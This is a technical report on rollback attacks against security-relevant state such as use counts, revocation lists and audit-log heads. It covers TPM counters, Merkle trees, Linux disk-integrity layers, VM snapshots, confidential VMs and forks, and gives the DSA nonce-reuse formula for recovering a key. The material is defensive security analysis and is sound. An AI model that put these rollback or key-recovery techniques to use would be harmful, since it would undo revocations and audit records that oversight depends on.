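# Rollback resistance for safety-relevant state: what software, TPM counters and hardware roots of trust can guarantee

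## What is a rollback, and what does it mean to resist one?

A rollback attack makes a computer system accept a genuine but outdated copy of its own state. The attacker saves a copy of the system's records, lets the system keep running, and later restores the copy, erasing everything recorded in between. They don't need to forge data or break encryption. The attack is hard to prevent partly because administrators do the same thing for good reasons when they restore a backup or a snapshot.

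A rollback attack does the most damage to records that should only move forward, such as a count of how many times someone has used a permission, a list of revoked permissions, or the end of an audit log. Work on rollback resistance tries to keep these records from moving backwards, drawing on operating systems, security chips and data replication between machines.

### The release gate

For example, a program called a release gate might guard one item. It may release the item at most ten times, and only with an approval that nobody has revoked. The gate keeps a use count, a list of revoked approvals, and a log head. The log head is a short cryptographic fingerprint that covers the latest entry in the gate's audit log and, through it, all earlier entries. After every change, the gate signs these three records together with a key that only it holds and writes them to disk.

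Suppose an attacker copies the gate's files after the third release. The gate makes seven more releases, the count reaches 10, and the eleventh request fails. Meanwhile, the security staff revoke two approvals. The attacker then stops the gate, restores the copied files and restarts it. The gate reads a count of 3 and accepts the signature, which is valid because the gate made it. The log head also matches, since it dates from the third release too. The gate can now make another seven releases, for a total of seventeen, and the two revoked approvals work again. The attacker can repeat the process, and each restore allows seven more releases.

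Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) use almost the same example in *ROLLBACCINE*. Their program stores a count of password attempts on disk and blocks the account after ten. An attacker can keep guessing indefinitely by repeatedly crashing the program and restoring the disk to a point before the count went up. If the password is a four-digit PIN, ten guesses have a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, but restoring the disk between rounds of ten lets the attacker try all 10,000 PINs in a thousand rounds.

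### Unaltered, but out of date

Encryption keeps the gate's records confidential, so someone who copies the files cannot read them. The signature protects their integrity, and the gate rejects a file if even one digit of the count has been changed. The attack works without reading or changing the records because they lack freshness, the property that the state presented is the latest one as well as unaltered. *Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues), an early design for protecting small security programs, described the danger as a program running on a "correct but stale version" of its state. Authenticated encryption provides confidentiality and integrity in one step but does not provide freshness, as *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) points out.

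A valid signature on the records from use 3 shows only that the gate once produced them, which remains true when they are out of date. A date or version number in the file does not help by itself, because an attacker who restores the old file also restores the old number. To detect a stale file, the gate must compare it with something the attacker did not restore, and software has nothing to compare it with if the attacker can restore all of its storage.

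While the gate is running, its working memory can serve that purpose. Chu and colleagues call an attack an online rollback when the attacker swaps the disk's contents while the program is running. A program that keeps checksums of its data in memory can detect this. In an offline rollback, the program first crashes, which wipes its memory, and the attacker then changes the disk. After restarting, the program cannot distinguish the attack from an ordinary power failure.

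### Replays, forks and honest crashes

In a replay attack, the attacker resends an old message to a recipient whose own state is current. Someone who presents a revoked approval to the gate a second time is replaying it, and the gate defends against this by checking its list. Parno and colleagues distinguish this from a rollback, in which the recipient's own state returns to an earlier version. After a rollback, the gate therefore accepts replays that it would otherwise have refused.

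A fork is a pair of live copies that continue separately from the same state. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) treats starting several instances of a program as a second way to cause the same harm as feeding it old data. Two gates that both start from a count of 3 can make seven releases each, although neither count goes down.

An ordinary crash can also return the gate to an earlier state. Disks and operating systems hold recent writes in temporary buffers, and a power cut destroys whatever has not yet reached the permanent medium. Suppose the gate's states are numbered in order from 0 to *n*, and *p* is the last one that the disk has confirmed as permanent. If the gate writes its versions strictly one after another, an ordinary crash brings it back in some state *k* with *p* ≤ *k* ≤ *n*, whereas a rollback brings it back with *k* < *p*. Chu and colleagues similarly define the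 attack as altering what the program reads from disk so that it reflects only a prefix of the earlier operations.

A gate that releases the item before saving the new count can lose the record of that use in a crash, so an attacker who times the crash well doesn't need an old copy. Chu and colleagues make the same point about their password program, which depends on one line that forces the new count onto the disk. Without that line, an attacker could get past the limit by causing crashes alone, even if the defence against rollback were perfect. The gate must therefore release the item only after the disk confirms the new count.

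A restore changes only the records, so items that have already left through the gate stay out. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, found this mismatch between restored state and the outside world in AI agents that resume from saved checkpoints. A one-time approval can authorise the same action twice because restoring the agent does not undo what it has already done.

### Detection and resistance

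A program has state continuity if its state only moves forward, even across crashes, reboots and attacks. Parno and colleagues divide this into safety and liveness. Safety requires that no attacker can force the program into an invalid state, or into a valid state by an invalid step. If the gate's count is 10, for example, an attacker must not be able to change it to −1, which is an invalid state, or to 3, which is a valid state but an invalid step from 10. Liveness requires that a crash never leaves the program unable to advance.

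A design can easily achieve the first half at the expense of the second. Suppose the gate relies on a counter in a chip, and the power fails after the counter has gone up but before the matching records reach the disk. Every existing copy of the records is now at least one step behind the counter, so the gate permanently refuses them all, even though no attacker was involved.

*Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) sets three requirements. First, stale state must never pass as fresh. Second, a program that has accepted an input must either continue with that input or never advance. Third, a sudden loss of power must never leave the program unable to resume. Without the second requirement, an attacker could submit one password, watch the result, crash the machine and submit a different password as though the first attempt had never happened.

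Chu and colleagues give the pair of definitions that matter most for comparing mechanisms:

- Rollback detection means that the program always notices the attack. It may have lost its data and be unable to continue, but it never runs on stale state. The attacker gets a denial of service and nothing more.
- Rollback resistance, in the strict sense, means that the program also recovers, to a state that it could have reached had there been no attack.

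A gate that only detects rollback stops when it is given the files from use 3. A gate that resists rollback gets the records of use 10 from another machine or store and continues to refuse the eleventh request. Resistance takes more resources than detection because that other machine or store must still have the records. A counter can show that a file is old, but it cannot reproduce the missing revocations.

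A halt is the milder failure for the gate, since a stopped gate releases nothing. But if a system is meant to raise alarms or switch something off, a halt may be what the attacker wanted.

Not all writers use the terms this way. Parno and colleagues use "rollback resistance" to mean refusing stale state, and they exclude denial of service because an attacker could always turn the computer off. Their design recovers from an accidental crash but stops if someone deletes the newest records, so under Chu and colleagues' definitions it offers detection plus crash recovery.

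### What a reset gives back

The gate's records are typical of a wider class of records where the older copy is more permissive and the attacker chooses when to take that copy.

| Record | What an older copy restores |
|---|---|
| Use count | Uses already spent |
| Revocation list | Approvals withdrawn since the copy |
| Failed-attempt count | Fresh guesses at a password or PIN |
| Log head | A shorter audit log that still verifies, and room to continue it differently |
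| Policy version | Rules, or a program, that somebody has since tightened or repaired |

Parno and colleagues built three small programs that show the different harms a rollback can cause. The first demands a long password after three wrong entries of a short one. An attacker who can roll it back can keep trying short passwords until one works. The second answers statistical questions about private records, adding noise to each answer, and each answer uses up part of a fixed privacy budget. An attacker who repeatedly restores the budget can collect enough answers to average out the noise and expose individuals. The third signs messages and ties each to one step of a counter, so that no two messages can carry the same number. After a rollback, it will sign a second message with a number it has already used. The log head is vulnerable to the same attack: two auditors could see different eighth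 entries, both properly signed.

Rolling back a policy version overlaps with a separate problem, rolling back software. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) distinguishes the rollback of state from the rollback of software, in which an attacker reinstalls an outdated program with known vulnerabilities to reach data that the old version had protected. If an earlier version of the gate had a bug in its revocation check, restoring that version does as much harm as restoring the old list.

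### The hardware terms

Most defences put the missing reference point into hardware. The hardware root of trust is the component whose correct behaviour all later checks assume.

A monotonic counter is a stored number that can go up but never down. In the usual construction, as Burke and colleagues describe it, the program computes a short digest of its whole state, appends the counter's current value and signs the result. On the next start, it compares the value in the saved file with the value in the counter. If the file is old, the two values won't match.

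A TPM, or Trusted Platform Module, is a standard security component that holds keys, counters and measurements of the software that started the machine. It also has a little protected memory, which it can restrict to one particular program. It cannot run a program such as the gate. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) notes that a typical TPM also cannot ensure that the data presented to it are correct.

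A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that runs programs. By the Consortium's definition, outsiders cannot read or alter the data in use there, and they cannot alter the code. Some TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, hold a single program, while others, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, hold a whole virtual machine.

Sealing means encrypting data so that only a given device, in a given software state, can open it. A program in a TEE seals its state so that it can be stored on an untrusted disk. As *Chimera* (2026) stresses, sealing protects the data's integrity but not its freshness. The gate's sealed file from use 3 therefore opens just as readily as the one from use 10.

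Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about what software it runs or what value it holds. A remote user checks the signature against the processor maker's certificates, then compares the reported fingerprint of the code with the one they expect. This can establish that the right gate is running, but not that it has read the right records.

A TEE protects state only during execution, so buyers can easily overestimate its protection against rollback. Keshavarzi and Chockler (2025) observe in *TEE Is Not a Healer* that once the power is off, someone can replace the stored state with an older version without detection. According to Burke and colleagues, the first SGX hardware had trusted counters but TDX and SEV have none, so programs on those two need a TPM, a hardware security module (a dedicated device for guarding keys) or an external counter service. The Consortium lists rollback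 and replay among the grey areas that some vendors cover and others don't.

### Who holds the old copy

How much protection a mechanism gives depends on who is attacking. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, sorts attackers into other tenants of a shared machine, malicious administrators, people with physical access, and the manufacturer and its supply chain. This report follows the same order but separates the administrator of the gate's own system from the operator of the machine it runs on.

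1. An ordinary process is a program without special rights on the gate's system. File permissions should keep it away from the records. Attackers of this kind, plus a limited set of outsiders on the network or at a USB port, are the ones that the Linux kernel's threat model has historically covered, according to Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*.
2. An administrator of the gate's system can copy and replace any file, and can stop and restart the gate at will.
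3. The operator of the host machine controls the hypervisor, the software beneath the virtual machines, and can copy or restore the gate's entire virtual machine without ever logging in to it.
4. A person with physical access can cut the power, tap the lines between chips, or unplug the disk and clone it. Parno and colleagues note that cloning defeats even an operating system that guards its files flawlessly.
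5. The hardware maker, or anyone who extracts the built-in keys from its supply chain, could vouch for a processor that is not genuine.

Each rung roughly includes the powers of those before it, except that the hardware maker may have the keys but no access to the machine. For a rented cloud server, the third and fourth rungs tend to merge because the provider also owns the building. ANSSI gives a malicious cloud provider as its example of a physical attacker.

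Most research designs aim at the third rung. Parno et al. and Chu et al. both assume an attacker who can control the storage and crash the machine at any moment, but cannot read secrets out of the hardware. Sources differ on what vendors promise beyond that. ANSSI reports that vendors exclude all physical attacks, while the Consortium counts simple ones as in scope, such as plugging an attack device into a port, and excludes only long or invasive work on the chip. Even on the third rung, ANSSI is stricter than the vendors. It does not consider confidential computing (protecting data in use with TEEs) secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks.

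Burke and colleagues add another attacker, the authorised insider, who has no fixed place on the ladder. The insider has legitimate access and may issue commands, including the command to restore an earlier version. A counter that stops every outsider would not stop this restore, because the system is designed to allow it.

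## What can software alone guarantee?

Software alone can detect almost any change to the gate's records. The available checks differ in how much old data an attacker must restore to get past them, from one file for the simplest to everything at once for the most thorough. No software check can detect an attacker who restores everything at once.

### Tags, signatures and chains

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that a program computes from data and a secret key. An attacker who changes the data can't compute a matching tag without the key. An ordinary checksum has no key, so an attacker can recompute it after changing the data, as Brož, Patočka and Matyáš (2018) note in *Practical Cryptographic Data Integrity Protection with Full Disk Encryption Extended Version*. If the program includes each record's position in the MAC calculation, it can also detect when someone has moved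 a valid record.

A digital signature does the same job with two keys. The gate signs with a private key, and auditors check the signature with a public key, which cannot create signatures. *Offline Untrusted Storage with Immediate Detection of Forking and Replay Attacks* (van Dijk, Rhodes and colleagues, 2007) states that neither method can guarantee freshness. As a result, an attacker who restores old data to a device's external memory can bring back keys that the owner had revoked, according to Trusted Firmware, a project that writes security software for Arm processors.

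A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, or hash, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same one. A hash chain links log entries by including the previous hash in each new one. If *x*ᵢ is the *i*th entry and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, then

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *x*ᵢ).

The gate's log head is the latest of these hashes. Someone who holds *h*₁₀ can detect whether any of the first ten entries has been changed, removed or reordered. But *h*₃ is also the correct head of a three-entry log, so an attacker can delete entries 4 to 10, restore *h*₃ as the head and leave a valid chain. Each entry is checked using the one after it, so nothing in the log can be used to check the last entry.

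### A tree over four records

The gate can sign its three records together because they are small. Signing a whole disk again after every write would take far too long. A Merkle tree, which is a hierarchy of hashes, avoids this. Suppose the gate adds a fourth record, the version number of its release policy. The tree then has three levels:

- four leaves: *a* = H(use count), *b* = H(revocation list), *c* = H(log head), *d* = H(policy version)
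- two middle hashes: *left* = H(*a* ‖ *b*), *right* = H(*c* ‖ *d*)
- one root: *root* = H(*left* ‖ *right*)

To check the use count, the gate reads the count and two stored hashes, *b* and *right*. It hashes the count to get *a*, combines *a* with *b* to get *left*, combines *left* with *right*, and compares the result with the root it already has. It doesn't need to read the other three records. When the count goes from 3 to 4, the gate recomputes only *a*, *left* and *root*.

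Suppose that after the tenth release the attacker restores only the use count from release 3, along with its old hash. If each record had its own separate tag, the gate would accept this mixture. With the tree, the gate can detect it, because the old *a* and the current *b* do not produce the current root. The attacker must also restore the old root and the rest of the old tree, which is easy if they are all on the same disk. *On Scalable Integrity Checking for Secure Cloud Disks* (Burke, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2024) therefore assumes that the root is stored somewhere secure, such as a register on the processor chip, while the other hashes stay on the disk. The tree reduces the problem of keeping a whole disk fresh to keeping one short value, the root, fresh, but it cannot keep the root fresh itself.

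This protection substantially slows a busy disk. A 1 TB disk has about 268 million blocks of 4 KB, so each read or write takes at least 28 hashes. In write-heavy tests by Burke, Sheatsley and colleagues, the standard tree cut throughput by nearly 60% on a 16 MB disk and by 75% on a 4 TB disk, compared with encryption alone. They recovered part of the loss by moving frequently used blocks closer to the root, which gave speeds up to 2.2 times those of earlier trees. Some older systems saved time by postponing the checks, but Burke and colleagues rule this out because it breaks the freshness guarantee.

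### Append-only files and counters in files

Ordinary programs can add entries to an append-only file but cannot change existing ones. The operating system enforces this rule, but an administrator can switch it off, and someone who swaps the disk bypasses it.

The gate could also keep a version number in a separate file and refuse any records with a lower number. An attacker who knows about the file will restore it too. Hiding copies of the number in several places catches an attacker who misses one, but not one who restores the whole disk. A power failure during an update can also leave the copies disagreeing without any attack, so the gate has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can exploit that tolerance.

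### Disk-integrity layers

Several products check data between the file system and the disk, so programs need no changes to use them. Three of these, dm-crypt, dm-integrity and dm-verity, are part of Linux. The fourth in the table is MlsDisk (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a virtual disk for TEEs.

| Layer | Altered block | One old block restored while running | Whole disk restored while off |
|---|---|---|---|
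| dm-crypt | Not detected, but reads as garbage | Not detected | Not detected |
| dm-integrity with keyed tags | Detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| dm-verity | Detected | Detected | Detected only if the expected root comes from elsewhere |
| MlsDisk | Detected | Detected | Not detected |

dm-integrity stores a tag for every disk sector. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-integrity* page, it writes each sector and its tag to a journal first, so that a crash leaves either both or neither. The tags normally sit on the same device as the data, and an attacker can restore an old sector together with its old tag. An administrator can put the tags on a second device, but this helps only if the attacker cannot restore that device as well. Brož and colleagues designed the layer for ordinary disks and say plainly that it does not protect against replay. They had in mind cases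 such as a laptop that comes back to its owner after a theft or a border check, where detecting altered data is already useful.

dm-verity uses a Merkle tree, but the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page describes it as read-only. It can protect program files, but it cannot hold a use count that has to change.

MlsDisk can detect when an attacker replaces a single block with an older version while programs are still writing to the disk. Its upper layers rely on hashes in the layer below, and the lowest layer is a small journal in which each block contains the MAC of the previous one. Only the TEE's working memory protects the journal's last block, so Xu and colleagues exclude the case where an attacker restores an old copy of the entire disk while the TEE is off. To address this case, they propose numbering every forced write and keeping the latest number in a small trusted store.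 They ran their benchmarks without this extension, so the results don't include its overhead.

They also warn that an attacker may have more old states to choose from than the program's developer expects. When a cache fills up, the system can write half-finished states to disk between deliberate saves. An attacker who captured such states from an earlier secure file system could gain full access to a protected Redis database.

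### Why no start-up check can catch a full restore

Let *D*₃ be everything the gate can read at start-up, as it was just after the third release. This includes the records, tags and hashes, any keys on the disk, and the program itself.

1. In an honest history, the power fails just after the third release. The gate restarts and reads *D*₃.
2. In a rollback, the gate makes ten releases. The attacker stops it, restores *D*₃ and restarts it. The gate again reads *D*₃.
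3. The gate's decision depends only on what it reads and on any random numbers it draws. It reads the same data in both cases, and the random numbers have the same odds.
4. The gate therefore continues with the same probability, *q*, in both cases.

Refusing to continue after the honest power cut is a false alarm, with probability 1 − *q*, and continuing after the rollback is a missed attack, with probability *q*, so the two error rates always add up to 1. A gate that always restarts after an honest power cut misses every such rollback, and one that catches 90% of such rollbacks also refuses to restart after 90% of honest power cuts.

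The argument assumes that the attacker can restore everything the gate reads, that stopping the gate clears its working memory, and that nothing the gate receives from outside at start-up depends on releases 4 to 10. The argument still holds if the gate replaces its signing key after every release and deletes the old one, because restoring *D*₃ also restores the old key. It also holds if the gate uses a key inside the processor, as sealing does. The attacker can't access that key, but it never changes, so it is the same in both histories.

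A reliable clock is only slightly better. The gate can use it to detect that its records are old, but cannot tell whether an attacker restored an old copy or the machine had been off. If the gate re-signed its records every minute and refused any that were more than an hour old, an attacker could use only copies from the last hour, but the gate would also halt after any outage longer than that. On a hostile host, the clock may be wrong anyway.

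The argument fails if there is one memory that the attacker cannot restore to an earlier state and whose contents change along with the gate's state. This memory can be very small. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work showing that a trusted monotonic counter can replace the trusted storage. An outside party that remembers the latest state would also be enough. Van Dijk and colleagues observe that a user's own devices could keep the counter if one of them were always online, or if a majority were always reachable. If any device may be offline at any time, the devices cannot reliably agree on the counter's value.

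### The password program and the forced write

The forced write in Chu and colleagues' password program guards against well-timed crashes rather than restored files. The program handles each guess in four steps:

1. Read the number of guesses from its file and add one.
2. If the result is above 10, block the account.
3. Otherwise, write the new number to the file and force it onto the disk.
4. Compare the guess with the real PIN and return the answer.

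The forced write uses `fsync`, an operating-system call that waits until the disk reports the data as permanent. The program counts each guess before answering it, so an attacker gains nothing if the machine crashes between steps 3 and 4. The published code is a sketch, and a working version would also have to return to the start of the file before writing the new number.

Suppose instead that the program does not force the write, and that the number on the disk is 4. The program writes 5, but the operating system holds it in memory for the moment. The program tells the attacker that the guess was wrong, and the attacker crashes the machine before the 5 reaches the disk. After the restart, the file still contains 4, so the attacker can keep guessing as long as each crash comes in time. Chu and colleagues do not count this as a rollback, because an ordinary crash could have left the same file.

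Unforced writes can also reach the disk out of order. A crash might preserve the gate's new log head but lose its new count if the two were in separate files. The gate signs all three records together, so a mix of old and new records would fail the signature check.

A forced write is only as reliable as the disk that confirms it. *dm-x*, a proposal for another Linux disk layer, points out that a hostile cloud volume may discard writes. The volume could confirm that the 5 is permanent, discard it, and return the 4 after the next restart. This does count as a rollback under Chu and colleagues' definition, and `fsync` cannot prevent it.

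### Where software is enough

While the gate is running, it can detect any stale record using the latest root hash in its memory, unless the attacker can also alter that memory or restore an earlier version of it, for example from a full snapshot of a running virtual machine. Storing hashes doesn't take much memory. Chu and colleagues' system needs 2.4 GB to hold all the hashes for a 600 GB disk, or 9.6 MB if it moves the bottom two layers of its hash tree to the disk. The gate has only a handful of records and needs to keep just one hash in memory.

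If the gate detects a rollback this way, it must not restart automatically. A restart would erase the hash that exposed the attack, and the gate would then accept the old disk. Before the gate is restarted, someone should compare its records with a copy kept elsewhere.

Software can also protect the records across restarts if the attacker has no write access to them. Running the gate under a separate account and letting only that account change the files is enough against an ordinary process. An administrator of the gate's system can override those permissions, so the records, or at least the log head, must also go somewhere that this administrator does not control. This could be write-once storage, which accepts new entries but prevents anyone from overwriting or deleting old ones, or a log server under different management.

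If the gate only sends entries to a log server, the server can reveal a rollback afterwards, when a second, different fourth entry arrives. To prevent the rollback, the gate must ask the server for the latest log head at start-up and refuse to run without an answer, so the gate can't start during a server outage. The request should contain a new random number, which the server signs together with the log head. Otherwise, an attacker could replay an old answer.

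Some systems can tolerate later detection. Van Dijk and colleagues describe SUNDR, a network file system that detects forks once its users can compare what they have seen, for example every night. But the gate could allow seven extra releases before a nightly comparison.

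## What changes inside a virtual machine?

On a physical machine, someone who swaps the gate's files while it is running gets caught, because the latest root hash is still in working memory. A virtual machine weakens this defence because the host's software can save and load the machine's memory, much like a file.

The hypervisor gives each virtual machine, or guest, what looks like a computer of its own. Four routine operations can affect the gate's records:

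- A snapshot saves the guest's state at one moment. Ristenpart and Yilek (2010), in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, distinguish a full snapshot, which includes active memory, from a volume snapshot, which contains only the disks.
- A restore returns the guest to a saved state.
- A clone is a second guest that starts from the first one's saved state.
- A live migration moves a running guest, with its memory, to another host and then stops the original.

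After someone restores a volume snapshot, the guest boots with empty memory from an old copy of its disk. The same offline rollback can happen to a physical machine. Ristenpart and Yilek report that Amazon EC2, Microsoft Azure and Rackspace all used volume snapshots in 2010.

A full snapshot also defeats the check in memory. Suppose the host's operator takes one just after the third release and restores it after the tenth. The gate resumes with a count of 3 on disk and the root hash from release 3 in memory. The two agree, so the check passes.

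Start-up checks don't help either, because restoring a snapshot resumes the gate without restarting it. A gate that fetches the latest log head from a log server only at start-up would not fetch it again after a restore. It would have to do so before every release, and even then the operator could take the snapshot after the log head arrives but before the item leaves. Each restore of that snapshot would repeat the release. To prevent this, a service outside the guest has to control the last step, for example by holding the item's decryption key and keeping its own count.

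An operator who can take full snapshots of an ordinary virtual machine can also search them for the gate's signing key or the item itself, so a hostile operator can do worse than roll the machine back. Rollback matters more when staff are allowed to restore machines but not inspect them, or when an administrator undoes a bad update and accidentally restores an old use count.

### The first accounts

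Garfinkel and Rosenblum gave an early account of these problems in *When Virtual is Harder than Real* (2005). They compared a physical machine's history to a straight line and a virtual machine's to a tree, in which any saved point can start several branches. Security tools had been designed for the straight line. Going back to an earlier point can undo a security patch, re-enable a disabled account or bring a retired encryption key back into use. Rollback also requires the host to store past states, so a key that the guest has deleted may survive on the host.

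One of their examples was S/KEY, a login system that sends one-time passwords over the network unencrypted. This is safe only because each password works once. If someone rolls the server back, it will again accept passwords that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum also predicted that if a snapshot is taken after a program draws a random number but before the program uses it, every run from that snapshot will use the same number. They based this on how the systems worked and did not test it. As remedies, they proposed keeping security records in storage that a rollback does not touch, and notifying the guest after a restart so that it can replace its keys.

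Ristenpart and Yilek found this problem in widely used web browsers. They loaded a browser, took a full snapshot, and visited two servers, restoring the snapshot before each visit. To set up an encrypted connection, the browser sends the server a secret from which both sides derive the session's keys. Firefox sent the same secret to both servers in every trial, on Windows and on Linux, unless the user moved the mouse enough to add fresh randomness. Chrome did the same on Linux if it had visited an encrypted site before the snapshot. When both servers received the same secret, either could decrypt a recording of the other's session. On Windows, Chrome, Internet Explorer and Safari never sent the same secret to both servers.

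Their attack on the Apache web server was more serious because it exposed a long-term key. The server used DSA, a signature scheme that needs a new secret random number *k* for each signature. Let *x* be the private key, *q* a public prime, H(*m*) the hash of the message, and *r* a public value derived from *k*. The other half of the signature is

*s* = *k*⁻¹(H(*m*) + *xr*) mod *q*.

If the server signs two different messages with the same *k*, then *r* is also the same, and anyone who sees both signatures can solve for the two unknowns:

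*k* = (H(*m*₁) − H(*m*₂)) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂) mod *q*

*x* = (*s*₁*k* − H(*m*₁)) / *r* mod *q*

Ristenpart and Yilek restored the server five times in each of six set-ups and compared the runs in pairs, which gave ten pairs per set-up. In both VirtualBox set-ups, all ten pairs reused the signing randomness. In the VMware set-ups, between none and six pairs did. The server mixed the current time into its random numbers, so correcting the clock after a restore should have prevented the reuse, but in most of the set-ups that corrected the clock, the server began answering requests before the correction.

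A rollback can therefore let an attacker forge records. If the gate signs its records with DSA and an attacker gets it to sign two different sets of records with the same *k*, the attacker can compute the gate's private key and sign any count. Ristenpart and Yilek propose mixing the message and the key into the random number just before use, so that different messages get different values of *k* even after a reset. This protects the key, but the restored gate still has the wrong count.

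The tested browsers and servers are long out of date, but the weakness also appeared in Linux's own random number generator. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) reports cases in which the generator produced identical bits each time the guest resumed from the same snapshot.

### The generation identifier

Windows 8 and Windows Server 2012 introduced a notice similar to the one Garfinkel and Rosenblum had proposed. Microsoft's *Virtual machine generation identifier* describes a number that the hypervisor shows to the guest through a virtual device. The hypervisor changes the number when the guest may have returned to an earlier state. A program stores a copy of the number and compares it with the current one before a sensitive operation, such as a database commit. A restore brings back the program's stored copy but not the hypervisor's current number, so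 the two no longer match.

The table combines the list in VMware's *Which vSphere Operation Impacts Windows VM-Generation ID?* with the effect of each operation on the gate.

| Operation | Effect on the gate's records | New identifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a snapshot, with or without memory | They go back | Yes |
| Restoring a backup of the whole machine | They go back | Yes |
| Cloning or importing a machine | They fork if both copies run | Yes |
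| Replicating a machine | The replica may be behind, or may fork | Yes |
| Live migration | None, if the original stops | No |
| Pausing and resuming | None | No |
| Rebooting, or restarting after a host failure | None, apart from writes that had not reached the disk | No |

The identifier's best-known use is in domain controllers, the servers that hold the accounts of a Windows network in Microsoft's Active Directory. Controllers copy changes to one another. Each numbers its own changes, and its partners record the last number they received. A rolled-back controller would reuse old numbers, so its partners would ignore its new changes as ones they already had.

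Rickard Nobel AB explains that a controller therefore generates a new Invocation ID, which its partners use to track its changes, when it detects a new generation identifier. According to a user's post in Red Hat's *Does RHEV support VM-Generation ID?*, the controller also discards its reserve of identifiers for new accounts. Otherwise, it could assign a new account an identifier that already belongs to another.

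A restored domain controller can recover because its partners still have the changes it lost. A gate that runs alone has no partners. It can detect from the identifier that it has been rolled back, but not which approvals staff have revoked since the snapshot, so it should stop and wait for someone to supply the missing records.

If a snapshot is taken after the gate has compared the identifiers but before it releases the item, the restored gate releases the item without checking again. Microsoft offers a mode in which the driver notifies the program of any change, but the notification may arrive after the gate has released the item. The identifier also does not change when an administrator restores the gate's files from inside the guest, because the hypervisor is not involved.

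The guest cannot rely on the identifier if the host is dishonest. The guest reads it from a device that the hypervisor controls, and Microsoft's description includes no signature or other proof of where the identifier came from. The host can restore a snapshot and present the old identifier again. The stored and current identifiers then match, and the gate continues.

### Virtual TPMs

A virtual TPM is software that accepts the same commands as a TPM chip. A guest can create a counter in it that no command can lower. But the virtual TPM has to store its state somewhere, and anyone who can restore an earlier copy of that state can lower the counter without sending a command.

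In *simTPM*, Chakraborty, Hanzlik and Bugiel (2019) compare two designs for the Xen hypervisor. The software-only design runs the virtual TPMs and stores their state in a privileged virtual machine that manages the others, so the counters and rollback protection depend on the integrity of that machine's software. The second design runs the virtual TPMs on a separate security processor with its own protected storage. Chakraborty and colleagues rate this design's counters and rollback protection as highly as those of a hardware TPM, but they assume, without testing, that the processor protects the stored state.

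Suppose the gate signs a virtual TPM's counter value into its records, and the counter and the latest record have both reached 10. If the host restores only the guest to its state at release 3, the latest record contains 3 while the counter still reads 10, so the gate can detect the rollback. If the host also restores the virtual TPM's state from release 3, both values are 3 and the gate continues without detecting the rollback.

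The provider must therefore choose whether ordinary snapshots include the virtual TPM's state. If they do, restored machines work smoothly, but their counters roll back too. If they don't, the counter can expose a rollback, but the gate also refuses every legitimate restore. Live migration adds another difficulty because a virtual TPM has to move with its guest. Its state must be able to leave the machine, and the original host must then delete its copy.

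Besides checking that a rented virtual machine has a TPM, customers should therefore find out where the provider keeps the virtual TPM's state, who can write to it, and whether snapshots, backups and clones include it.

### Confidential virtual machines

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX encrypt a guest's memory, so the host's software can neither read it nor change it unnoticed. *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX Applications* (Kisand and Randmets, 2025) explains that the memory encryption in recent Intel processors protects integrity at least against software attacks, but does not cover certain hardware attacks, including replaying old memory contents.

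The check in memory therefore works again against a host that attacks only through software. Such a host cannot put the old root hash back into a running gate, so the gate can detect a swapped file.

The host still controls the power and the disk, so it can force a crash and roll the disk back offline, just as on a physical machine. Chu and colleagues warn that developers often move existing programs into confidential virtual machines unmodified, believing that the hardware will protect them. A program that keeps its records in a database is just as vulnerable, because the database relies on the same disk.

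TDX also has no sealing, as Kisand and Randmets point out, so a guest can't get a disk key from the processor the way an SGX program can. A separate key service could check the guest's attestation and then send it the key. But attestation doesn't show whether the disk is current, so the service would also have to keep track of the latest version of the gate's records.

Chu and colleagues report that all the major cloud providers offer at least one kind of confidential virtual machine, and that their production systems have separate defences for stored data. Google's Confidential Space, Microsoft's Confidential Containers on Azure and Amazon's Bottlerocket operating system all verify the disk's integrity. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), a ledger that runs in TEEs, uses a Merkle tree to protect against rollbacks. These products do different jobs, and a customer can't assume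 that any of them keeps a gate's use count fresh. Like dm-verity, a system that compares the disk with a hash fixed in advance can't protect a count that changes.

### Two gates at use 9

Suppose the gate has made nine releases when someone clones its virtual machine, creating a fork. Each copy grants a tenth release, for a total of eleven. In general, if *c* copies start from a count of *n* and each continues to ten, the total is

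*n* + *c*(10 − *n*).

If an approval allows ten releases, two copies of the virtual machine taken after the ninth use can make 11 releases in total, and five copies taken after the third use can make 38. If staff send a revocation to only one copy, the others still accept the approval.

Memory encryption should stop the host from duplicating a running confidential guest, but the host can still shut the guest down, copy its disk and boot two guests from the copies. Attestation does not reveal the duplication, because both guests run the expected program.

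The same can happen to SGX enclaves, the protected areas that each hold a single program. Kisand and Randmets describe a host that starts several enclaves from one program file and chooses which saved state to give each. Users may be unable to tell whether they are talking to the original or a fork. A program that splits its state into several files must also prevent the host from mixing files from different forks.

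A monotonic counter does not by itself prevent forks. Kisand and Randmets note that a forked enclave can take its counter through the same values as the original. If each gate has its own copy of the counter, both copies go from 9 to 10 without a conflict. If the gates share one counter outside the copied state, the first gate to make a release raises it to 10. The second gate can then detect that its count of 9 is out of date, provided that each gate checks and raises the counter in a single step. Otherwise, both gates could read 9 before either raises it.

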